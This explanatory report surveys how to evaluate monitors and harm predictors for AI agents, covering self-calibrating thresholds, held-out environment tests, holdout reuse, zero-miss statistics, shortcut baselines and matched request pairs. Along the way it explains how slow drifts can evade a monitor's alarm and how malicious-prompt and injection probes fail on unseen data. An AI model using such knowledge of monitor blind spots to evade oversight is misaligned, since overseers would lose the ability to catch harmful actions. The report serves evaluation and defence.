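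Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, restates the known guarantee for such rules. If the threshold stays within a range of width *D*, the alarm rate over *T* runs differs from α by at most *D*/(η*T*), whatever the scores are. With a range of 1 and the same η, the alarm rate over 1,000 runs would be between 4% and 6%. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so 950 runs without an alarm followed by 50 alarms in a row would also satisfy it.

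The rule achieves this by adjusting the threshold to any lasting change, including a harmful one. If a fault permanently raises every score by δ, Atarmla proves that it causes about δ/η extra alarms in total, after which the alarm rate returns to normal. If the insurer's agent started including more medical details in every summary and all its scores rose by 0.3, staff would see about three extra alarms. If the scores instead rose by 0.001 per run, the alarm rate would be 6% rather than 5% for as long as the rise continued, and staff might easily overlook the difference.

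A better rule can't fully avoid this. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to *v* per run in either direction. If harmless drift lowers scores by *v* per run while a fault raises them by 2*v* per run, the scores rise by *v* per run, which harmless drift alone could also cause. Atarmla proves that no monitor limited to a false alarm rate of α under all such drifts can guarantee a probability above α of detecting a fault this slow.

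If staff check whether each alarm is real, the insurer could raise the threshold after false alarms and leave it unchanged after real ones. A gradual rise in leaks would then no longer push the threshold up, provided staff recognise the leaks.

### Recalibrating in the new environment

Calibrating on new runs avoids most of these assumptions. As long as a new branch doesn't change again, 19 harmless runs from it are enough to limit the false alarm rate to 5% on average, and 59 are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. Someone has to confirm that those runs are harmless, so the insurer also needs to know when recalibration is worth the effort.

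*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by language models, found that a fixed threshold exceeded its limit more often as the shift grew. The paper suggests estimating the size of the shift from newly scored records and recalibrating when it nears the size at which the old threshold would exceed its limit. For smaller shifts, the old threshold may still work in practice, but the original guarantee does not cover the new environment.

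A new threshold can't correct a bad ranking. If the predictor no longer scores harmful runs above harmless ones, which can happen when the two kinds of request are closely matched, recalibration can bring false alarms back within the limit while the predictor still misses most of the harm.

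## Testing on environments held out of training

Before the insurer moves to new branches, it can estimate how well the predictor will work there by training it on some of its current branches and measuring how far its performance falls on the others. This test is easy to get wrong, because information about the test branches can reach the predictor in several ways, and because a few hundred harmful runs can hold much less evidence than you would expect from their number.

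### Three ways to split the data

The insurer should divide its labelled runs in three ways and report the result of each:

- By trajectory: a run and all its prefixes go either to training or to testing.
- By scenario: all runs that share a request, a customer file or a template stay together.
- By environment: every run from one branch stays out of training, and each branch takes a turn as the test.

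Splitting the data by trajectory can reveal that a predictor has memorised single runs, but not that it has learned to recognise requests. If staff ran the same renewal request 20 times with small changes, about 16 runs would go into the training set and 4 into the test set, and the predictor could label those 4 by recognising the request. Keeping all runs of a scenario in the same set prevents this. A large dataset can contain few distinct scenarios. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) used 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, but these came from only 40 groups of user tasks and had 99 distinct combinations of the features that the predictor used.

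Only the split by environment can expose a predictor that relies on a branch's footer.

Suppose the insurer's predictor has an AUC of 0.97 when the data are split by trajectory, 0.92 when split by scenario and 0.80 when split by branch. The drop to 0.92 suggests that the predictor partly recognises requests, and the further drop to 0.80 suggests that it depends on something about the branches. But the test runs differ between splits, and holding out a branch leaves less data to train on. It would be fairer to score the same runs from one branch with two predictors trained on equal amounts of data, only one of which was trained on other runs from that branch.

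The insurer also has to decide what counts as an environment. *EarlyEval* (2026) tests predictors of how an agent's run will end on agents absent from training. Each agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. In one benchmark, a held-out agent's model could still appear in training with a different scaffold. The researchers therefore ran two stricter tests, one that removed every run sharing the agent's model from training and one that removed every run sharing its scaffold. If the insurer plans to change language models, it should likewise remove every run by one model from training, in all branches, and test on those runs.

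### Choosing settings without the test environment

A developer has to choose which layer a probe reads, how strongly to penalize large weights, and what threshold to use. Making these choices by comparing results on the held-out branch would let that branch influence the predictor, even if none of its runs were in the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who introduced DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. They describe two legitimate ways to choose them. A developer can hold back some data from every training environment, pool it, and pick the settings that do best on the pool. Or the developer can hold out each training environment in turn, pick the settings with the best average score on the held-out environments, and retrain on all the training environments. Gulrajani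 and Lopez-Paz consider choosing settings on the test environment an invalid way to compare methods. Where they report such results, they label them and allow each method only 20 tries.

With twelve branches, A to L, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Set branch A aside.
2. Train and compare all candidate settings using only branches B to L.
3. Retrain with the best settings on B to L, and set the threshold on calibration runs from those branches.
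4. Score branch A once.
5. Start again with branch B set aside, choosing the settings afresh.

The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the final figure describes the procedure rather than a single predictor. Each choice within a round also needs its own data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) fits a probe on 40% of the examples, picks its layer on another 20%, sets its threshold on another 20%, and tests it on the remaining 20%.

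The choice of layer and token position can greatly affect a probe's accuracy on held-out datasets. When Fomin compared seven combinations for a malicious-prompt probe, overall accuracy on these datasets ranged from 72% to 82%, and accuracy on one of them ranged from 7% to 63%. Reporting only the best combination would mean reporting a choice that required the test labels.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect of such a choice in a related problem, the evaluation of routers, which send each request to one of several language models. Researchers usually compare a router with the safest single model. Choosing that model on the test data made it look safer than the one a developer would have chosen on the training data. The difference in harm rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits and 4.5 to 11.3 points when whole categories of request were held out of training. It was largest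 with 44 models to choose from and smallest with two. Choosing the model on the test data therefore distorts the result most in tests meant to measure shift.

Holding out training environments in turn imitates the move to a new environment, but it showed no clear advantage over pooling them in a test by Zaveri (2026), *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The test used image classifiers and 64 candidate settings. The selection rule took the 16 settings that did best on pooled data, then picked the one with the highest average accuracy minus standard deviation across held-out training environments. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on 14 new environments. It beat pooling by 0.1 percentage points on average (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), winning in five environments and losing in nine. This doesn't prove the two methods equal, but it gives the insurer little reason to do the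 extra work of holding out environments.

### How repeated use spoils a held-out set

Suppose the insurer holds out a branch with 20 harmful runs and tests 50 versions of its predictor on it. Each version has a true recall of 80%, meaning it catches 80% of harmful runs. If the versions' misses are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one version catches 19 or more of the 20, a measured recall of at least 95%. The insurer would pick that version, but its recall in the next branch would still be 80%.

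Developers can correct for this if they list all the versions in advance. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the standard formula. To measure *T* predictors, each to within ε of its true performance, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all *T* figures are that close, the test set needs

ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

examples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, one predictor needs 738 examples and twenty need 1,337, so extra predictors are cheap. But the formula fails when each version depends on how the last one scored, which is how people normally work. The simple remedy is a fresh test set for every version, which for twenty versions comes to about 26,700 examples.

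*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more efficient remedy called Thresholdout. The developer never sees the held-out data, only a program's answers about it. If a predictor's result on the held-out data is close to its result on the training data, the program confirms that and reveals nothing else. If the results differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the developer doesn't overfit too often. The guarantee assumes independent examples from one distribution, so it covers overfitting to the held-out runs but not a change of branch. With only 20 harmful runs, the noise would probably be too large for the answers to be useful.

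Using several test environments also helps, because settings that suit one by chance are less likely to suit them all. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that adding test environments reduced the advantage researchers gain by using test data to choose settings. The insurer could rotate ten branches through the procedure above while it develops the predictor, and leave two more unscored until the final version is ready.

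### Malicious prompts from unseen datasets

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* applies the environment split to classifiers of malicious prompts, treating each dataset as an environment. The benchmark has 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or tool results. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17 to hold out one at a time, and tested linear probes on four language models.

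| Language model | AUC, random splits | AUC, whole datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models scored practically the same on the random splits, although two of them lost about twice as much as the others on new datasets. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets were no better as a check. The Llama probe's AUC on them was 0.997, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. When Fomin held out each of the six datasets completely, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points. The gaps in the table may be a little too small, since for most of the models Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

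Some of the fall in AUC may come from the way Fomin combined the results. Fomin calculated the 0.912 from the pooled scores of 17 probes, so it drops if one probe's scores run higher than another's, even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. These differences would still be a problem in use, where one threshold has to work everywhere. The best threshold varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73.

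### Looking for the cause of the gap

Fomin suspected that the probes were recognising datasets, and tested whether this was possible by training a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time. The probes could therefore have relied on recognising the dataset, but this doesn't prove that they did.

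The next step was to measure how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let *w<sub>j</sub>* be the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on everything, and *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's retention is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = min<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(−*i*)</sup> / *w<sub>j</sub>*.

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when a different dataset is left out each time, its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. A probe trained without the last dataset would hardly use the feature. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The exact share means little because it depends on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

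A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool results, a genuine sign of such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. When Fomin deleted all 14 of Llama's shortcut features, average AUC on the held-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

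Seven standard fixes failed to close the gap, including giving some datasets or categories more weight, balancing the classes, and adversarial training, which penalises a model for features that reveal the dataset. They changed the overall result on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came when Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset; removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34 on one of tool attacks. These directions seem to overlap with those that carry signs of an attack, so a developer can't simply delete them. Fomin did not tune the fixes exhaustively, and a better version of one might do more.

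A held-out dataset can closely resemble one that is still in training. Two of the 17 datasets consist entirely of harmful requests, and the probe's accuracy on them was 71% when Fomin held out one at a time and 45% when both were held out. If two of the insurer's branches share a manager and a set of templates, the insurer should hold them out together.

### How far the result carries

Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short. The code and datasets are public. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test in *Latent Undertow* with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, but they work for the same company, so this is not an independent replication. Their linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 under random splits. When datasets were held out of training, five probe designs had average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the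 seven datasets that contain both classes.

Recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell much further. The linear probe caught 97% of malicious prompts under random splits but an average of 39% on held-out datasets, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset using its own labels. Recall on individual held-out datasets ranged from 0.5% to 94%. One held-out dataset consisted of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools over several turns, and at the default threshold all five designs flagged at least 97% of them. Of the 29 datasets, this one is probably the most similar to the insurer's ordinary work.

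Both papers test on prompts rather than trajectories, though a few of the prompts include tool calls. Their labels describe what someone sent to a model, not whether an agent went on to do harm, so the gap may be a different size for a harm predictor. Results on robot trajectories are some reason to expect a large gap, since SAFE did much worse on unseen tasks when it monitored a real robot.

PAN, an annual set of text-analysis competitions, included a task on written trajectories in 2026. Entrants had to judge whether a model's reasoning trace, its step-by-step working, was safe, given the user's query. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. The model's macro-F1 was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the official test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the classes were balanced.

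The test traces differed from the training traces in almost every visible respect. Training traces were in one language, had 40 to 56 steps and ran to 8,000 characters or more. Test traces covered at least 15 languages and averaged 5 steps and 424 characters. The scores of three simpler methods also fell, by between 0.14 and 0.29. Condrey concludes that validation and test scores were inversely related, but the four methods ranked in nearly the same order on both. The main exception was a classifier based on word statistics, which overtook XLM-RoBERTa on the test. Validation therefore ranked the methods fairly well but predicted their test scores very poorly.

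Condrey did better by judging the query and the response separately. A language model judged whether the query was harmful, and a list of phrases in 22 languages detected refusals. A trace counted as unsafe if the query was harmful and there was no refusal. This rule scored 0.640 in the test, and combining it with other signals scored 0.660. The winning team's entry scored 0.75. Condrey lists test scores for seven methods, so if those scores guided the final choice, 0.660 slightly overstates how well the method works. The rule would also be useless for the broker's email, where the request is innocent and the harm is in what the agent did.

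### When the held-out labels follow different rules

These classifiers may lose points on a new dataset for correctly applying the definition of harm they were trained on, which the new dataset may not share. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten labelling schemes in its collection of datasets, no two of them equivalent. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that looks up a written policy before it judges, gives an example of a disputed label. A model gave instructions when asked how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The original dataset labels the answer safe, but the policy that the guard applied forbids false information that could harm the public.

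Sadhu and colleagues report results that fit the reply. They tested a probe on eleven collections of text, some about regulatory breaches and others about unsafe content. Its AUC averaged 0.849 when they trained it on examples from the collection under test and 0.728 when they left that collection out of training. When they held out a whole family, either all the regulatory texts or all the safety texts, AUC fell to about 0.5. Definitions differ most between the two families, but so do subject and style, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

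Fomin's results suggest that definitions of harm are only part of the explanation. The two datasets of harmful requests define harm in much the same way, yet the probe caught 91% of the requests in one and 43% in the other. The harder dataset includes requests with background text, and this difference in input may explain part of the gap.

Relabelling can separate the two causes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a project that relabelled samples from nine safety datasets under one scheme. Three language models from different companies labelled every sample, the researchers kept the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed, and annotators reviewed the disputed ones. The insurer could do this on a small scale by having staff relabel 100 random runs from the held-out branch under the rules used in training, without seeing the predictor's scores. If the predictor was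 wrong on 30 runs by the branch's own labels and on 18 by the new ones, the change of rules accounts for a net 12 errors, leaving 18 to explain.

The sample of runs to relabel has to be random. If staff relabel only the runs that the predictor got wrong, its measured accuracy can rise but never fall. The audit behind the diabetes example has this weakness because it covered only cases where the guard and the original label disagreed, so it could not find cases where both were wrong.

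The reply also doesn't make the score from the random split a reliable estimate of performance in use, because the predictor will lose the same points there if a new branch has new rules. The remedy would be different, though, since the predictor would need the branch's written rules as an input.

### No misses is not a miss rate of zero

If the predictor catches all *n* harmful runs in a test and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equals 5%. This is the same calculation that gave 59 harmless runs for a 5% false alarm limit. The limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 30 harmful runs without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%. The approximation is poor for very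 small tests. For the insurer's five harmful runs it gives 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

When a test has both hits and misses, a similar calculation gives exact limits. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 trials with a different change to the scene and no other red object. At 95% confidence, its success rate is at least 3.5% in the first setting and at least 64.1% in the second. If a harm predictor caught 38 of 50 harmful runs, the same calculation would put its recall at 64% or more.

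The usual exact method, Clopper-Pearson, sets the lower limit at the success rate for which a result at least this good would occur 5% of the time. For 4 successes in 50, the limit is 2.8%. Vincent and colleagues get a slightly higher limit by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This removes the small safety margin that the older method has because counts are whole numbers, but two people with the same data can get slightly different limits.

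Both methods assume that no run affects another and that conditions stay the same throughout. Vincent and colleagues advise deciding beforehand how many runs to do and how to choose the starting conditions. Continuing until enough runs succeed would break the assumptions, as would testing as daylight fades. The limit also applies only to the setting that produced the runs, so fifty runs with the red object give no limit for a blue one. Intuition is a poor guide to how much such a change matters. In simulation, recolouring a can and the floor made one robot perform much worse, while recolouring a cube made little difference to another.

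### Runs from the same environment overlap in what they show

A test with 300 harmful runs and no misses seems to limit the miss rate to 1%. But suppose the runs come from ten branches, 30 from each. If the predictor can read one branch's files, it will probably catch most of the harmful runs there, so the thirtieth run adds much less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

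1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of runs per environment and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same environment. At ρ = 0, all runs are independent. At ρ = 1, the predictor catches either all of a branch's harmful runs or none, and each branch counts as one observation.

With *m* = 30 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7. The 300 runs therefore give about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%, instead of the 1% it would be if all 300 were independent. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of collecting the runs, with no misses and ρ = 0.3.

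| Harmful runs | Environments | Runs from each | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 31 | 9.7% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 300 | 33 | 9.1% |
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

Collecting the 300 runs from a hundred branches instead of ten would lower the limit to 1.6%, but ten times as many runs from the same ten branches would barely lower it.

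The insurer can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, because every branch has the same perfect result, so it would have to borrow a value from a test in which predictors did fail. One candidate is the test of David and colleagues' linear probe, whose recall ranged from 43% to 100% on nine held-out datasets that were entirely malicious. Dividing the variance of those nine figures by *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is their average, gives a ρ of about 0.26. Nine datasets of prompts are weak evidence about office agents, but 0.3 is at least a realistic guess. The correction itself is approximate, because it is meant to adjust variances, not limits based on zero misses.

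Published intervals have the same problem. Fomin reports a held-out AUC of 0.912 with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915, calculated as if the 105,000 prompts were independent. That interval applies to new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but for a new dataset the variation between datasets matters more. The linear probe of David and colleagues averaged an AUC of 0.814 over seven datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Treating the seven as a random sample gives an interval for the average of roughly 0.66 to 0.97, and the AUC on a single new dataset could easily fall outside it.

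The insurer can avoid guessing ρ by counting branches instead of runs. Before testing, it decides what counts as a pass at a branch, such as catching at least 27 of 30 harmful runs. If all ten branches pass, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 26%, so about a quarter of similar branches could still fail. This limit is higher than 10% because it applies to whole branches rather than single runs, but it is closer to what the insurer needs to know before it opens the next branch.

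The insurer has only five real harmful runs, too few for any of these tests of recall. If all five came from one branch, holding out that branch would leave no harmful runs to train on. The 1,750 harmless runs are enough to measure false alarms branch by branch. To test recall, staff could insert medical lines into routine runs from every branch, though runs altered in the same way by the same people would form their own cluster. Even if the predictor caught all five real harmful runs after training without them, the insurer could claim only that recall is at least 55%, and only for the branches those runs came from.

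## Testing whether the predictor has learned harm or a shortcut

A predictor can do well on branches held out of training for the wrong reason. Suppose harmful runs at the insurer are longer than harmless ones in all twelve branches. A predictor that only measures length would pass every held-out test, then fail when the company adopts an agent that writes more. Length would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of harm. A predictor doesn't necessarily use a shortcut just because one exists, as Fomin's classifier for naming datasets illustrated. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the predictor with baselines that can use only shortcuts, and from changing the trajectories to see whether its scores respond to signs of harm or to shortcuts.

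### A baseline that never sees the trajectory

The easiest test requires only a table of past runs. The developer calculates the share of harmful runs for each type of task, flags every run of the riskiest types, and compares the recall and false alarm rate of this rule with the predictor's. If they are about equal, the predictor's scores are no evidence that it learned anything from the agent's behaviour.

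Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, studied a problem much like the broker's email, in which an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company. They ran an agent on 40 simulated tasks, usually several times each, and collected 357 trajectories. Their monitor records three facts about each trajectory: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Because an email can't be undone, an agent that sends one after reading sensitive data is rated "violated" for the rest of the trajectory.

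The monitor forecasts violations with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances by counting transitions in the training data. An agent at "mild" had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to "elevated" and a 13% chance of moving straight to "violated". From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

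0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

The chance of a violation within five steps is about 46%. The researchers fitted a separate chain for each of four task categories. The monitor looks up the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps and raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold.

On 72 test trajectories, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, a recall of 94.7%, and flagged 4 of 34 safe trajectories, a false alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe trajectories. But the paper's counts for all 357 trajectories show how well the category alone predicts violations.

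| Category of task | Trajectories | Violations | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori don't report a baseline that uses only the category, but readers can calculate one from this table. Flagging every trajectory in the research, communication and data-handling categories catches 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flags 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (11.7%). This rule performs about as well as the monitor without using any information about what the agent did.

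The match on the test set is probably even closer. The researchers put about a fifth of the trajectories in the test set and kept the mix of categories and outcomes the same, so the category rule should catch about 36 of the 38 test violations and flag about 4 of the 34 safe trajectories. The monitor caught exactly 36 and flagged exactly 4. The chains may explain the match, given that the paper favours an alarm threshold of 0.4 to 0.5. For system administration and code debugging, the chance of a violation within five steps is below 5% from every state, so the monitor never raises an alarm. For data handling, the chance is 56% to 67% from every state, so it always raises one.

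The monitor's task was also easier in the test than it would be in deployment. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not split the data by scenario, so runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing. The labels came from the same three facts that the monitor uses, so the monitor was forecasting when a violation would occur under its own rules. Those rules don't depend on what an email contains, so at the insurer, every email sent after the agent had opened a sensitive file would count as a violation, even if it included no medical lines. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that in some of the violations they counted, the agent may have correctly removed the sensitive details.

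These objections apply less to the monitor's estimate of when a violation will come, because the category doesn't determine the timing. Every research and communication trajectory ended in a violation, so only the timing was left to predict in those cases. The monitor's alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and mostly two to seven steps before. An operator could let the agent work until the alarm instead of stopping it at the start. The paper doesn't compare the monitor's timing with that of a simpler rule, such as raising an alarm whenever the agent opens a sensitive file.

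### Base rates and tool names

A baseline that ignores its input can score well on some measures. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examines two datasets of single steps by tool-using agents. In the one based on the AgentHarm benchmark, 525 of 731 steps are unsafe, so calling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard, a guard model built to judge tool calls, scored 0.902.

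That small lead understates what the guard learned. Harmful interactions in this dataset had about seven steps each and harmless ones fewer than two, so a few long harmful interactions dominated the score. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a fairer weighting that counted every interaction equally, TS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.719. Calling everything unsafe would then score only about 0.54, so the guard's lead over that baseline is larger.

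In the dataset based on AgentDojo, a lookup table labeled each step using only the name of its tool, giving each tool its most common label in the training data. Its F1 was 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same four domains, which included banking and travel. When a whole domain was held out of training, F1 fell to 0.495, barely above the 0.45 from calling every step unsafe. Only 17% of steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain, so the table had no entry for most of the held-out steps.

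A guard might use the same shortcut, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger found evidence that TS-Guard doesn't rely on it alone. In the AgentHarm data, they found 16 groups of steps in which the tool and its inputs were identical but some steps were safe and others unsafe. TS-Guard's average score was 0.92 for the unsafe steps and 0.41 for the safe ones, and the safe steps didn't score higher in any group. The insurer could group its own runs by branch, request type and tool, then check whether its predictor still separates harmful from harmless runs within a group.

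### A baseline that counts words

A predictor that uses the whole trajectory may still respond mainly to the words in it. A developer can check this by training a second classifier only on how often each word or short phrase occurs, using the same training and test data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect malicious prompts.

Each probe learned from one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless prompts, and was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how much more common each word or phrase is in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. The probes' near-perfect accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

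Wang and colleagues report that the probes' accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on datasets absent from training. Their detailed results show falls of 56 to 99 points on two sets of malicious prompts, but only 4 to 21 points on a set of harmless ones. The probes labeled almost everything harmless, and one caught none of the malicious prompts in one set. The threshold may explain some of the fall, because accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't measure whether a probe still ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones. Fomin's probes, which trained on many more datasets, still ranked held-out prompts fairly well.

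Word counts can also show that a benchmark is too easy. Sadhu and colleagues tried them on seven benchmarks for judging whether a text complies with a written policy. On four of the seven, a word-count classifier that never saw the policy did so well that the benchmark couldn't show whether a detector was using the policy. On one of these four, the classifier's AUC was 0.98, while the researchers' own activation probe scored 0.78.

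Sadhu and colleagues also tested a baseline that used a direction in a language model's activations that distinguishes positive from negative film reviews. On regulatory cases from 20 domains, it had an average AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.952 for their probe. The baseline presumably did well because regulatory violations sound like bad news. The probe clearly beat the best simple baseline in 11 of the 20 domains, one fewer than the minimum they had set before the experiment.

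Comparing the probe with a word count is most informative in environments held out of training, where the word count also loses any advantages specific to the training environments. McKenzie and colleagues' probes clearly beat word statistics on new datasets. In Sadhu and colleagues' test on eleven collections of text, the probe and the word count had the same average AUC on collections absent from training, but the average hid where each one worked well and where it did little better than chance (0.5). On regulatory cases the probe scored 0.78 and the word count 0.52, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.55 and the word count 0.87.

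A fair comparison also has both methods flag the same number of runs. *Strained Coherence* (2026) compares a detector of conflict in coding agents' reasoning with a count of marker words. By one measure, the marker-word count separated failed runs from successful ones slightly better, by 51 percentage points to 47. But when each method flagged 16 runs, 15 of the detector's had failed, compared with 14 of the marker-word count's. A difference of one run is too small to show that either method is better. Both methods flagged ten of the same runs, all of which had failed, so using them together may be more informative than choosing between them.

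### Requests that differ in what makes them harmful

A predictor can score the same as a word count without using the same features, so matched pairs are a more direct test. Each pair contains two inputs that are as similar as possible except for what makes one of them harmful, so a shortcut such as the topic or the branch footer is the same in both.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmless versions of malicious prompts by replacing the harmful content and keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had therefore learned to associate certain phrasing with malice, probably because few of the harmless prompts in the training data would have been phrased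 like the malicious ones.

Single words also caused false alarms: the probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues point out that the underlying language models were right at least 96% of the time when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. That result covers only the original datasets, so we don't know whether the models would also have judged the rewritten prompts correctly.

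*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) introduced a harder test made of 450 pairs of requests, with both requests in a pair on the same topic. In each pair, one request is for help with something harmful, and the other is for legitimate work such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. Schwarz fitted a probe to each of five language models using 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests from public datasets. The probes' AUCs were between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

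The probes worked much worse as alarms than you would expect from these AUCs. At the original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests paired with them. At the same thresholds, they had flagged at most 1.2% of a standard set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. A low false alarm rate on one set of difficult harmless requests therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on legitimate work on dangerous topics.

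The probes still ranked the harmful member of a pair higher 83% to 93% of the time. Good ranking within pairs doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, because topics differ in their overall scores. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 0.9 and its harmless counterpart scores 0.7, while the harmful and harmless requests about picking locks score 0.5 and 0.3. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless request about malware.

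Recalibration didn't solve this. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the others, the average of the miss and false alarm rates was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the five probes met every criterion Schwarz had set in advance for this kind of failure, and the evidence on the other two was mixed. Other types of classifier, trained on the same activations, flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

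### What the matched requests leave open

Changing the training data helped more than changing the threshold. Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs from the main set, and their average error on held-out pairs from that set was 4% to 11%. The classifiers also ranked requests well in two other collections of pairs, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98. The activations of the three models in this test therefore contained useful information that classifiers trained on the broad datasets had not learned to use.

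Some of that information may be another shortcut. A word-count classifier trained on matched pairs reached an AUC of about 0.95 on the main set, so the wording of the pairs still contains hints about the label. A word-count classifier trained on the broad datasets had scored only 0.54 on the same pairs. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz alone assigned the final labels. Another language model then checked the pairs. Its judgments matched 94% of the labels, but it rated only 72% of the pairs as framing the request in the same way, so some pairs seem to differ in more than harm.

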